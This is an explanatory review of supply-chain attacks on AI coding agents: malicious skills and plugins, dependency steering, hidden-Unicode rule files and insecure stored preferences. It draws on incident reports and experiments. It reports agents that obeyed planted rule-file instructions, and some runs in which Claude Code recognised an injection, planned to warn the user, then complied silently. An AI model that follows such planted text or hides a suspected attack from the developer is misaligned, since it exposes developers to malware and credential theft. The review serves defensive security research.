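| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity, a newer agent |

GitHub says its platform already blocks names that imitate a commit hash, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR replies that Copilot can also install plugins from other hosts. If both are right, Copilot users who install only from GitHub face much less risk than those who also use other hosts.

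AIR found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations against all four agents, and told the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products in response, so AIR's word is not the only evidence that the flaw existed. AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, which is a claim about how many people might have been exposed. Help Net Security reports no attack that used the flaw.

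An agent with the fix will install the version that the marketplace approved, but somebody still has to review each new version before moving the pin to it. If the marketplace moves its pins automatically, a malicious update will arrive with a valid pin.

### What investigators have found in real bundles

The best-known campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted ClawHub. In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills it found there and judged 341 to be malicious, including 335 from ClawHavoc. Some of the ClawHavoc skills were disguised as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools or automatic updaters, and others used misspellings of ClawHub's name.

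Most of them used the same simple method, according to The Hacker News. A professional-looking page listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install before running the skill. On Windows, this was a downloaded archive containing a program that records keystrokes. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal, which eventually installed Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month. A few skills outside the main campaign hid a back door in code that otherwise worked, or sent the agent's credentials to an outside site.

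Other investigators saw the same campaign. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January, aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw (then called Moltbot), and a second group of 386 over the following days. Koi kept scanning and by 16 February had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The newer malicious skills included skills for coding agents and fake security scanners.

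The campaign continued after the original skills were removed. On 17 May, one account published two skills presented as assistants for TradingView, a charting service. Unit 42 found that they used the same false prerequisite with new servers. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. ClawHub deleted all five skills in Unit 42's report after Unit 42 notified it.

In a campaign on skills.sh, which Vercel runs, an attacker copied a repository and changed the copy after its skills were listed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from the repository's history and archived web pages. On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. Their text was still identical to the originals,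 so anyone who reviewed them at that point would have been right to approve them.

On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills. Its instructions were for the agent to fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it, which the guide described as part of the supported way to install Paperclip. That day the skills were eighth on the marketplace's trending list. The program searched for keys to other computers, cloud and database credentials, access tokens for package registries, and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent whatever it found to the attacker.

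A reader who opened only the main skill files would have missed the command, which was in the setup guide. Those files described ordinary tasks and used staged loading, directing the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. Some skills also referred to one another, so a skill without any harmful text could still lead the agent to the guide.

The attacker also uploaded two infected packages to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Investigators caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This is only one attacker, but it suggests that nobody was catching malicious skills as quickly as investigators caught malicious packages. Zenity warns that copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories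 and on users' machines.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of malicious or dangerous skills besides the Paperclip copies, and hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Chandran and Kavitha, writing for the security company CyberProof, describe a separate live incident in which a legitimate and widely used coding agent delivered and carried out a credential theft.

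### Why the counts of malicious bundles differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in six to fewer than one in six hundred. Where this table gives two totals with a percentage, the percentage is one total divided by the other.

| Who counted | What they examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, as cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | About 17% |
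| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| University and industry researchers, February 2026 | 98,380 skills from two registries | 157 (0.16%) |

The last row comes from HackerNoob Tips, a secondary source, so it deserves less confidence than Koi's figures for its own audit. But much of the difference comes from what each study examined and how it counted. Koi and Bitdefender looked at one marketplace with weak entry rules during an attack. A single campaign accounted for 98% of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit, and uploading another copy of the same skill takes an attacker almost no effort. The much larger study covered two registries and counted only skills its researchers had confirmed as malicious.

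The share of skills that Koi found to be malicious also fell in February, even though their number more than doubled, because the marketplace grew even faster. A falling share in a fast-growing marketplace doesn't mean that attackers have lost interest.

Definitions matter as much as the choice of marketplace. A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, such as a password left in the code. A risky skill has an ability that could cause harm, even if there is a good reason for it. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, includes all three in its severity ratings for skills. It rates embedded passwords and keys as high severity, whether the author left them by accident or planted them to steal data. It rates skills that fetch untrusted web content or have direct access to financial accounts as medium severity.

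Many useful skills have to do one of those things. Snyk's scheme will count a skill that reads web pages as risky, and may count an honest accounting skill too. Adding these to the malicious ones produces an alarming total that is a poor measure of attackers' activity. Writers also use the terms loosely. HackerNoob Tips says that the 157 malicious skills averaged 4.03 "vulnerabilities" each, then explains that these were parts of deliberate attacks rather than bugs.

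These percentages don't measure how many people an attack reached. Xiong and Zhang found that downloads on ClawHub are heavily concentrated, so a single malicious listing could reach more people than hundreds of others combined.

The Paperclip copies accumulated more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh, but Zenity Labs stresses that these are not separate users. The total combines the install counts of several skills from the same repository that often referred to one another, so one person could be counted many times. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attacker robbed.

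FakeGit's total of more than 14 million downloads is similarly limited, because it covers files from about 200 of the 7,600 repositories and a downloaded file does no harm until someone runs it. AIR's self-reported figure is for agents that ran a script, so it is closer to a count of victims.

### Whether a real attack has changed the code an agent wrote

In the incident reports discussed here, the attackers stole credentials, installed malware or tried to make money directly. None of the reports documents a bundle that altered the code an agent wrote for a developer. Some of the malicious skills contained harmful code, but the attackers had written it themselves.

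The closest case involves an agent's financial advice rather than its code. Unit 42 examined money-radar, a ClawHub skill that claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use its referral links, which credited the publisher. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list. The same design would influence an agent's code if the list contained software packages instead, but Unit 42 doesn't report anyone doing so.

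The skills.sh campaign's setup guide steered agents away from the legitimate Paperclip package and towards the attacker's copy. This changed which software the agents installed, but it didn't cause them to add that software to a program they were writing.

This absence is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Zenity found the Paperclip skills by running them and watching for suspicious behaviour, such as code that collected credentials. Unit 42 recommends looking for unexplained network connections after installing a skill. A rule that persuades an agent to leave out a security check would produce neither sign. The missing check would look like an ordinary programming mistake, and an investigator who later found the weakness would have little reason to suspect a text file the developer had downloaded months before.

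Attackers may also have had little need to steer agents into writing insecure code. Stolen credentials are useful immediately, whereas a weakness in someone's code is useful only if the developer releases the program and the attacker can find it. The tokens that the Paperclip attacker collected could in principle let a thief change a project's code or publish a new version of its package without influencing the agent.

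## Instructions that change which packages the code uses

Investigators' reports on real bundles describe theft and malware, so the evidence that a bundle can change the code an agent writes comes from demonstrations and experiments. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe one such change, which they call dependency steering. The developer makes an ordinary request, and the bundle leads the agent to use a package that the attacker controls.

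### Why a dependency is an effective target

A program brings in a package with a single short import line, but the package may contain thousands of lines of code and depend on other packages. A developer who reviews an agent's work reads the lines the agent changed and rarely opens the packages. By changing one package name, an attacker can therefore add a large amount of unread code to the program while leaving the reviewer little to notice.

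An import line names a package, but the developer or the agent also has to install it, for example with `pip install`, and malicious code can run at that point too. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package* (2025) describes malware on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, that started collecting credentials before installation had finished. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes a later attack on 170 npm packages, in which the code ran on installation even if no program imported the package. In both cases the attackers had infected real packages and didn't need to steer an agent, but a steered agent that installs a package exposes the developer to the same risk.

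In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus co-authored changes that added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading program, according to Pezo's *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*. The package posed as a data-validation tool and gave attackers access to users' wallets. According to an April report in The Hacker News (2026), it was a dependency of another package that the program used, so a developer who checked only the program's own list of packages wouldn't have seen it. The changes don't show why the model picked the package, so this case isn't evidence that a bundle steered it.

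### A demonstration: the same name from a different source

*When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) demonstrates, in Claude Code, a version of the attack that leaves the import line unchanged. Abutbul writes for Prompt Security, part of the security company SentinelOne. In the demonstration, a developer connects Claude Code to an unofficial marketplace and installs a plugin advertised as keeping Python packages secure and pinned to fixed versions. Nothing in the plugin's description is unusual.

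The developer then asks the agent to add httpx, a common library for making web requests, and to show how to call an outside service. Claude Code uses the plugin's dependency skill to install the library, and the skill fetches an altered copy of httpx from the attacker's server instead of the official registry. The skill also edits the project's list of required packages so that later installations get the same copy. The agent finishes the task with example code that works.

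The developer sees only routine messages about installing httpx and updating the list. The address of the attacker's server may appear among them, but Abutbul expects most people to overlook it. Reading the finished code wouldn't help, because a legitimate program would also contain `import httpx`.

Abutbul calls this "compromised automation" and distinguishes it from prompt manipulation. No one has to persuade the agent to prefer a strange package, because it delegates the choice to a tool it already treats as part of the project. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* compares the effect to taking over the developer's package manager, because the skill remains available in every later session. Removing the plugin may not be enough if the project's dependency list still points to the altered copy.

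This is one staged example, and Abutbul gives no success rate. It shows that the attack can work when a developer trusts an unofficial marketplace and the agent chooses the malicious skill, but not how often an agent would choose that skill or notice the unfamiliar server.

### How Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a rule file

Wang and colleagues measured a different form of the attack, in which the agent itself writes the attacker's package name. In their notation, an agent *A* takes a system prompt *s*, a request *q*, a clean rule file *r* and the repository context *C*, and produces the code *Y* = *A*(*s*, *q*, *r*, *C*). The attacker adds text that turns *r* into *r′*, so the agent produces *Y′* = *A*(*s*, *q*, *r′*, *C*) instead. The attack works if *Y′* imports the attacker's package where *Y* would have imported the real one.

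The researchers used automated search on a stand-in agent to refine the added text, then tested it on 8 harnesses and 13 models, though not in every combination. Six of the harnesses are open source (OpenHands, OpenCode, Aider, Pi Coding Agent, Cline and Kilo Code), and the other two are Claude Code and Cursor. The models ranged from small ones that run on a local computer to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

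The researchers built look-alikes of 10 Python packages, including numpy and pandas. Each look-alike had the same functions as the original, plus hidden code that only printed a message. The researchers put them on a local copy of PyPI, so agents could install them like any public package without exposing anyone outside the experiment. None came preinstalled, so an agent had to install them itself.

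They also switched off every confirmation, so no developer could object to an unfamiliar package before the agent installed it. The results are therefore probably too high for a developer who reads and approves each command, although the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Wang and colleagues report two success rates. The syntactic attack success rate (SASR) measures whether the agent's code imports the attacker's package. The deployable attack success rate (DASR) also requires the code to run and set off the package's hidden message. Both leave out tasks on which the agent wouldn't have used the real package anyway:

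```
SASR = tasks in T1 where the code imports the attacker's package / all tasks in T1
DASR = tasks in T2 where the code runs and triggers the package  / all tasks in T2

T1: with a clean rule file, the agent imports the real package
T2: with a clean rule file, the agent imports it and the code runs
```

DASR is a stricter test than SASR and closer to actual harm, but it can occasionally come out slightly higher because it has a smaller denominator. SASR still matters because a malicious import in a broken program can become dangerous once somebody fixes the program.

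### How often the agents used the attacker's package

In the main test, the agents imported the attacker's package on 79.3% of tasks on average, and on 67.7% the code also ran and triggered the package. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of exercises in which the agent writes a single file from scratch. The victim agents in this test used OpenHands with one of five openly available models.

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the victim's agent, but the stand-in agent used the same harness and model as each victim. The main averages therefore reflect conditions that favour the attacker. Other tests come closer to the assumption. In these, the researchers prepared the text on OpenHands with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B and then used it against different agents.

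| Test | Attacker's package imported | Code also ran and triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, average | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59% | 31–58% |
| Cursor, two model settings | 69–98% | 66–98% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75–94% | 29–63% |
| Data-science questions (DS-1000), average | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Refactoring whole projects (RefactorBench), average | 18.6% | 16.3% |

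The ranges cover five packages. Claude Code imported the attacker's package less often than the other agents, but still did so on between about a third and three fifths of the tasks. The average import rate across the Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode tests was 74.8%, not far below the rate in the main test, so the attacker doesn't seem to need a close copy of the victim's agent.

The type of task made a larger difference. In RefactorBench, the agent reorganises code across several files of an existing project, which is closer to much everyday programming than writing a new file is. The import rate there was 18.6%, or 8 of the 43 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's text has less influence because the project's code makes it a smaller part of the context.

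Another possible reason is that the files in a refactoring task already import the real packages, so the agent often has no new choice to make and would have to replace a working import. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 43 tasks, but it is still a reason not to apply the 79.3% to work on established projects.

### How much the automated search adds

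Wang and colleagues emphasise that their attack succeeded about five times as often as the Combined Attack, a fixed, hand-written template from earlier research on simple conversational settings. The template's success rate averaged only 15.0% for imports and 11.4% for code that ran.

The strongest existing method the paper compared against was TAP, which automatically finds prompts that get around a model's safeguards and was adapted here to package substitution. The paper gives no overall average for TAP, but the unweighted mean of TAP's results across the five packages and five models is 44.9% for imports and 33.8% for code that ran. The new method's rates are about 1.8 times TAP's for imports and 2.0 times for code that ran. In two of the 25 combinations of package and model, TAP did better at producing code that ran.

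The new method is still clearly stronger overall, but TAP's average may worry defenders more, because an attacker with a published tool could already succeed on nearly half of the tasks. Crude templates worked poorly in the comparison, so a test that used only them would make these agents look safer than they are.

The attacker needs very little text. In a typical OpenHands session, the added text made up 139 of the 13,826 tokens the model received, or 1%. The text also worked when it was placed later in the rule file, where a developer who skims the opening lines could easily miss it. In a test on OpenCode, the average import rate was 82.6% with the text at the beginning, 74.0% in the middle and 77.3% at the end.

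However, the legitimate part of that rule file was only 336 tokens long, perhaps 250 words. Jiang and Nam found that projects with Cursor rules averaged several hundred lines of them. These experiments don't settle whether the attack would work less well in a file of that size.

### Model capability, package popularity and the harness

More capable models were more likely to adopt the attacker's package, at least when the harness stayed the same. Wang and colleagues measured capability as the share of tasks on which an agent with a clean rule file wrote working code that met the requirements. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the attacker's package on 23–50% of tasks, depending on the package. Two much larger models, Qwen3-Instruct-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did so on at least 89% of tasks for every package.

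The researchers think that stronger models follow rule files more faithfully, including malicious ones. This is plausible, but the result is a correlation across models that also differ in training and maker. GPT-5.5, for instance, had a lower import rate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all five packages. A developer can't conclude from this that a weaker model would be safer or that the next model will be easier to steer.

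The harness mattered too. On the same model, the same text made agents replace numpy on 16% of tasks in OpenCode and 95% in Aider. Agents' capability didn't explain the differences between harnesses. With the model fixed, the correlation between capability and import rate was only −0.19, where 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers attribute such gaps mainly to the harnesses' different system prompts and ways of arranging the context.

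Popular packages were harder to replace. Wang and colleagues compared attack success rates with each package's downloads over 30 days and found a median correlation of −0.69 across the attack methods they tested. They suggest that a model has a stronger tendency to use popular packages because they appeared more often in its training data.

With only five packages, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Pandas is also an exception, since it is one of the most widely used Python packages but was the easiest of the five to replace in the main test.

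Numpy, the most popular of the five, had the lowest average import rate in that test, but the paper reports one numpy result inconsistently. For the same harness, model and method, the import rate is 81.8% in the main results and 24.7% in the comparison of models, while the other four packages' rates match. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their numpy results need particular caution.

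### What Claude Code did in 87 attacked runs

Success rates don't show why an attack failed. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the full records of 87 runs in which Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on numpy tasks under a malicious CLAUDE.md. The attack succeeded in 27 runs and failed in 60.

| Outcome | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Cited the attacker's text as a project requirement and used the attacker's package | 22 |
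| Success | Used the package without mentioning the text | 2 |
| Success | Recognised the attack and used the package anyway | 3 |
| Failure | Wrote the malicious import, then went back to numpy when it didn't load | 33 |
| Failure | Recognised the attack and refused | 16 |
| Failure | Used numpy without mentioning the text | 11 |

In most of the successful runs, the agent treated the substitution as an ordinary project rule. That is plausible, because a company may well require its own version of a public package.

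The three runs in which the agent recognised the attack and complied are more troubling. In the example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the agent identified the prompt injection in its reasoning and planned to warn the user, but its final message told the user to install the malicious package and gave no warning. The researchers think the agent complied despite its suspicion because the rule file seemed authoritative. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an agent that identifies an attack won't necessarily refuse or report it.

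More than half of the failed attacks nearly succeeded. In these 33 runs, the agent obeyed the rule file and wrote the malicious import, which failed because the package wasn't installed. The agent could have installed it from the local registry but went back to numpy. Including the 27 successful attacks, the agent initially followed the attacker's instruction in 60 of the 87 runs (69%).

In one of these 33 runs, the agent called the rule a probable prompt injection, but only after the error message. The missing package protected the agent, but a real developer might already have installed it in an earlier session. The 31% success rate therefore depends partly on how the experiment handled installation.

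The 16 refusals were more dependable protection because the agent objected to the instruction itself. In one refusal, it also told the developer it had ignored the rule and recommended checking the rest of the file. All 87 runs involved numpy, the package that Claude Code replaced least often, so the mix of outcomes could differ for other packages.

### Steering through skills

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with skills in May 2026, several months before Wang and colleagues' study. They inserted guidance about packages into a harmless skill and gave it to five open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In the main test, they asked the models for Python code for tasks where the relevant package was requests, a popular library for web communication. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's package appeared in an import line, an installation command or a list of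 required packages.

They compared an openly worded recommendation with text they had refined by automated search. These are the results for prompts based on popular packages:

| Model | Open recommendation | Refined text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100% |

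The three Qwen models, which specialise in code, followed even the open recommendation most of the time, far more often than agents followed the crude templates in Wang and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues took a single reply from each model, so there may have been less other text to distract the model from the recommendation than in a full agent session. The refined text worked less often on popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, with rates of 21–62%.

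When the open recommendation named a misspelling of `requests`, the models used that name in at most 14% of replies, apparently because they corrected it to the real one. The refined text largely prevented this correction and raised the rates to 61–100%. When the researchers removed the attacker's package name from the skill or obscured it heavily, the rate fell to zero. At least in these tests, the attack needed a name that the model could work out, so a careful reviewer can look for that name too.

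Liu and colleagues present the attack as one that preserves a skill's apparent purpose and avoids conspicuous instructions. However, in the tests that produced the refined text's high rates, the search rewarded only success, not how natural or inconspicuous the text was. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how far a skill can steer these models than of how well such a skill would survive human review.

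The researchers also held back only a tenth of the prompts for testing, used no commercial agents, and didn't measure whether anyone's machine was compromised. The study adds evidence that skills can steer package choices as rule files can, but its rates can't be applied directly to Claude Code or Cursor.

### How steering differs from invented package names

Wang and colleagues call their technique a "package hallucination attack". The name is confusing because package hallucination ordinarily means that a model makes up a package name on its own, without an attacker changing its instructions. An attacker can still exploit the mistake by registering the invented name and waiting for someone to install it, which is known as slopsquatting.

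Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 replies from five recent models and checked the package names against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions, depending on the model, referred to packages that didn't exist at the time.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, which makes these the most attractive for an attacker to register, but each appeared only about 26 times on average in the nearly 200,000 replies. Steering doesn't depend on a model happening to invent a particular name, because the attacker has already chosen one and uploaded the package. Checking that a package exists can catch an invented name that nobody has registered, but the attacker's package will pass.

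Attackers have so far registered few of the invented names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The rest aren't necessarily hostile, because researchers also reserve such names to protect others. Neither registry reviews a publisher's first upload, so publishing a package for a steering attack is as easy as registering an invented name.

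An invented package name can also become a standing instruction by accident. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one to a collection that received 47 skills written by a language model in October 2025, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions to run react-codeshift, a nonexistent package whose name blends those of two real tools. People copied the skills, mostly by duplicating the whole collection, until 237 repositories contained the instruction.

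Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published a harmless placeholder. After an initial burst of downloads, which he attributes to automated copying and security scans, one to four more followed each day. He believes these came from agents following the skills, although download counts don't identify who made the request. Nobody had planned an attack, and nobody was harmed. But anyone who had registered the name before him could have supplied code to those agents without writing or altering any skill.

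## Instructions that make the written code less secure

If a bundle gets the agent to write insecure code, the only sign may be a missing line of code, whereas a substituted package has a name that a reviewer can look for. Researchers have measured this effect less thoroughly than package substitution, and their results are less clear.

### The Rules File Backdoor

The security company Pillar Security published the first widely reported demonstration in March 2025. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) calls the technique the "Rules File Backdoor". Pillar's researchers wrote a rule file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice about web pages but also contained instructions in Unicode characters that the model received but a human reader couldn't see. GitHub's pull request review page didn't show the characters either, so the maintainers of a shared rule collection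 could have reviewed the file in good faith and still accepted it.

The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply didn't mention the script. Pillar also published a video of the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

Cursor told Pillar that its users were responsible for the risk, and kept that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub likewise said that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. The Hacker News reported the same position from both companies. According to Karliner, GitHub began showing a warning on 1 May 2025 for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning doesn't help against harmful rules written in visible text.

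Karliner gives no success rate and doesn't say how many attempts the demonstration took. The request was very simple, and anyone who read the finished page could have noticed the external script. He lists weak encryption, flawed login checks and missing input validation as other possible results of a malicious rule, but demonstrates none of them.

*Bad Memory* tested a similar attack by planting a visible rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that required every new Python file to include code that reads and prints the user's private key. When asked for a search algorithm, Claude Haiku 4.5 included the code in eight of ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did.

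The stronger models resisted in this small test, but Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to adopt the attacker's package more often. A likely reason for the difference is that code that prints a private key looks malicious, while an unfamiliar import doesn't. In this respect, advice to leave out a "redundant" check is more like the import than the code that prints a key.

### How code can pass its tests and still be vulnerable

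Developers mostly test whether a program does the right thing with sensible input. Suppose an online shop keeps its prices in a list, and this function in the C language looks one up:

```c
int price_at(const int *prices, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;   /* bounds check */
    return prices[i];
}
```

If the list has three prices, the valid positions are 0, 1 and 2. A test that reads each of them passes with or without the bounds check. C doesn't check whether a position exists, so without the bounds check, a request for position 500 makes the program read whatever is in memory beyond the list. The program may crash, or it may return data that the person making the request should never see. The tests catch the omission only if one of them requests a position outside the list.

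Agents write insecure code even without an attacker. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent tested wrote correct and secure code on only 23.8% of tasks. Those tasks recreate situations in which a vulnerability had entered the code, so agents should do better on ordinary work. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on real feature requests, in which an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%.

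*SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, the secure ones more often involved planning and testing for security requirements that the task hadn't stated. A rule that treats such work as clutter would therefore discourage steps that seem to matter for security.

An attacker can try to make an agent write code that works but is insecure. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) describes SWExploit, an attack on agents that fix bugs. It reports a success rate of 0.91 among patches that correctly fixed the bug, in the setting where the attack did best. SWExploit's patches also called the vulnerable code, whereas earlier attacks often produced vulnerable functions that did no harm because the rest of the program never called them.

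### An experiment with rule files that discourage checks

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether a rule file alone can make the written code less secure. They chose 12 classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and created two malicious rule files for each. A language model drafted the files, and the researchers revised them by hand.

Both versions present defensive checks as bad practice, on the grounds that internal code should trust whatever the calling code supplies. The qualified version, about 400 words long, recommends this approach. The forceful version, 600 to 700 words long, makes it a requirement, adds pressure about speed, and makes passing the tests the only measure of correct code. Neither version mentions security, names a class of weakness, or refers to the particular task.

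The researchers took three tasks per class, 36 in all, from SecRepoBench, a benchmark built on real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent fills in a missing piece of code. They used three agent configurations: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each configuration attempted every task once without a rule file, once with the qualified file and once with the forceful one. The request stayed the same and contained no reminder about security.

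The researchers tested function and security separately. A completion counted as functionally plausible if it passed every developer test that the project's own fix passes, and as secure if it compiled and withstood an input known to crash the vulnerable version. Six of Qwen's tasks lacked a result in at least one mode, mostly because the agent ran out of time, and the researchers left them out.

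The files had no consistent effect. The share of secure completions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the file, and rose in four of the six cases. The share of functionally plausible completions stayed between 80% and 92%.

The totals hide many changes on individual tasks. Comparing each completion written with a file to the same agent's completion without one gives 204 pairs. In 15 pairs, only the completion written without the file was secure, and in another 15, only the one written with it was.

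### Why the result settles so little

A language model given the same task twice can write different code, so the code for some tasks would have switched between secure and insecure even without an added file. The sign test is a simple way to judge whether the changes exceed this background variation.

The test leaves out tasks with the same result in both modes. If the file has no effect, each remaining task is as likely to change for the better as for the worse. The probability that all *n* changes go in the same direction, for better or worse, is then *p* = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

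| Changed tasks, all in the same direction | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

Researchers conventionally treat a result as significant when *p* is below 0.05. If every changed task becomes insecure, at least six must change to meet that standard. Any change in the opposite direction weakens the evidence. If seven tasks become insecure and one becomes secure, the net loss is still six, but *p* is about 0.07.

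The largest net change Santos de Moura and colleagues observed was three tasks out of 36. A change of six tasks would be nearly 17 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a file that made one task in ten insecure.

Pooling the 204 pairs narrows the uncertainty a little. If the pairs were independent, the even split would be compatible with an average change of about five points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger, because each completion without a file appears in two pairs and the three configurations share the same tasks. A very large average effect looks unlikely for these files and agents, but a loss of five points would matter to a company whose agents write thousands of functions.

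The researchers write that the results indicate the malicious file slightly affected security. Their data don't establish this, since random variation would also produce changes that cancel out. They are more justified in cautioning that a small effect in this experiment doesn't make rule files harmless.

The experiment did not repeat each task, so it could not show how often the result changes without any file. It also had no harmless control file. If security had fallen, it would have been unclear whether the harmful advice or simply the several hundred extra words caused the drop.

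Other choices in the study affect how widely the result applies. The malicious file was the only instruction file in the repository, and the researchers had refined it in a preliminary run, both of which favour the attacker. They used only repositories where tasks finished quickly, and each security test detected only the weakness the file targeted. They plan to run every task at least three times per mode, add a harmless file, and extend the study to all 318 tasks in the benchmark and to other agents.

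### What the agents told the developer

In the experiment, Claude Code named the rule file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it told the developer that it had added no extra checks because CLAUDE.md called for none, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. That code was insecure, whereas the code Claude Code wrote without the file was secure.

With OpenCode, the model mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never open. DeepSeek called the forceful file an attack in a third of its sessions, but never called the qualified one an attack. The forceful wording drew more suspicion without consistently making the code worse, so it offers an attacker no obvious advantage. Claude Code never called either file an attack, but its records contain only a summary of its reasoning, so the two harnesses aren't directly comparable.

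In 18 sessions overall, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in its final message in only four of them. The code was less secure than the same agent's work without a file in three of the 18 sessions, and more secure in two.

In one of the three losses, DeepSeek recognised the file as an attempt to make it write unsafe code and decided to disregard it, but its code was still insecure. The model may have followed the file's advice after all, or it may have made a mistake it sometimes makes without the file. One attempt per mode isn't enough to tell which. Either way, an agent flagging a suspicious file doesn't prove that its code is safe.

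### Insecure preferences stored in chat assistants

Researchers have found larger effects when the instruction reaches the model by another route. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied the notes that chat assistants keep about a user from one conversation to the next. In their scenario, a developer asks for a shortcut while debugging and doesn't realise that the assistant will remember it, and no attacker is involved.

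The researchers used 100 Python tasks and 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. For each task, they stored one preference for the most relevant insecure technique, such as an outdated hash function. (A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and an outdated one can let an attacker create two files with the same fingerprint.) They requested the code three times in separate sessions and compared it with code from an assistant without memory.

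The average vulnerability rate rose for every assistant in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. On the Python tasks, it rose by 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. The largest increase, 50.3 points, was for Qwen on only 19 Go tasks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025, and both models are now old.

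These preferences were also far more specific than the instructions in a shared rule file could normally be. The researchers based each one on a known insecure solution to the task they were about to set, and deleted it before the next task. An attacker who publishes a rule file doesn't know what its users will ask for. The attacker could list many insecure techniques in one file, but a long list would be easier to notice.

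When the researchers added 14 harmless preferences about matters such as variable names to the insecure one, ChatGPT's vulnerability rate on the Python tasks barely changed, going from 73.3% to 73.5%. This suggests that an insecure line can still affect the code when it sits among many ordinary ones, although a memory with 15 entries is much shorter than many rule files.

The assistants told users much less when the preference came from memory than when the researchers typed it into the request. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%, but both mentioned the typed preference in more than half. When the preference was typed, ChatGPT warned about the weakness in 67.4% of vulnerable answers and Gemini in 57.5%, compared with 27.6% and 15.2% when it came from memory. A rule file resembles a stored preference in that the developer doesn't type it during the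 session, but the harness loads it differently, so these rates may not apply to rule files.

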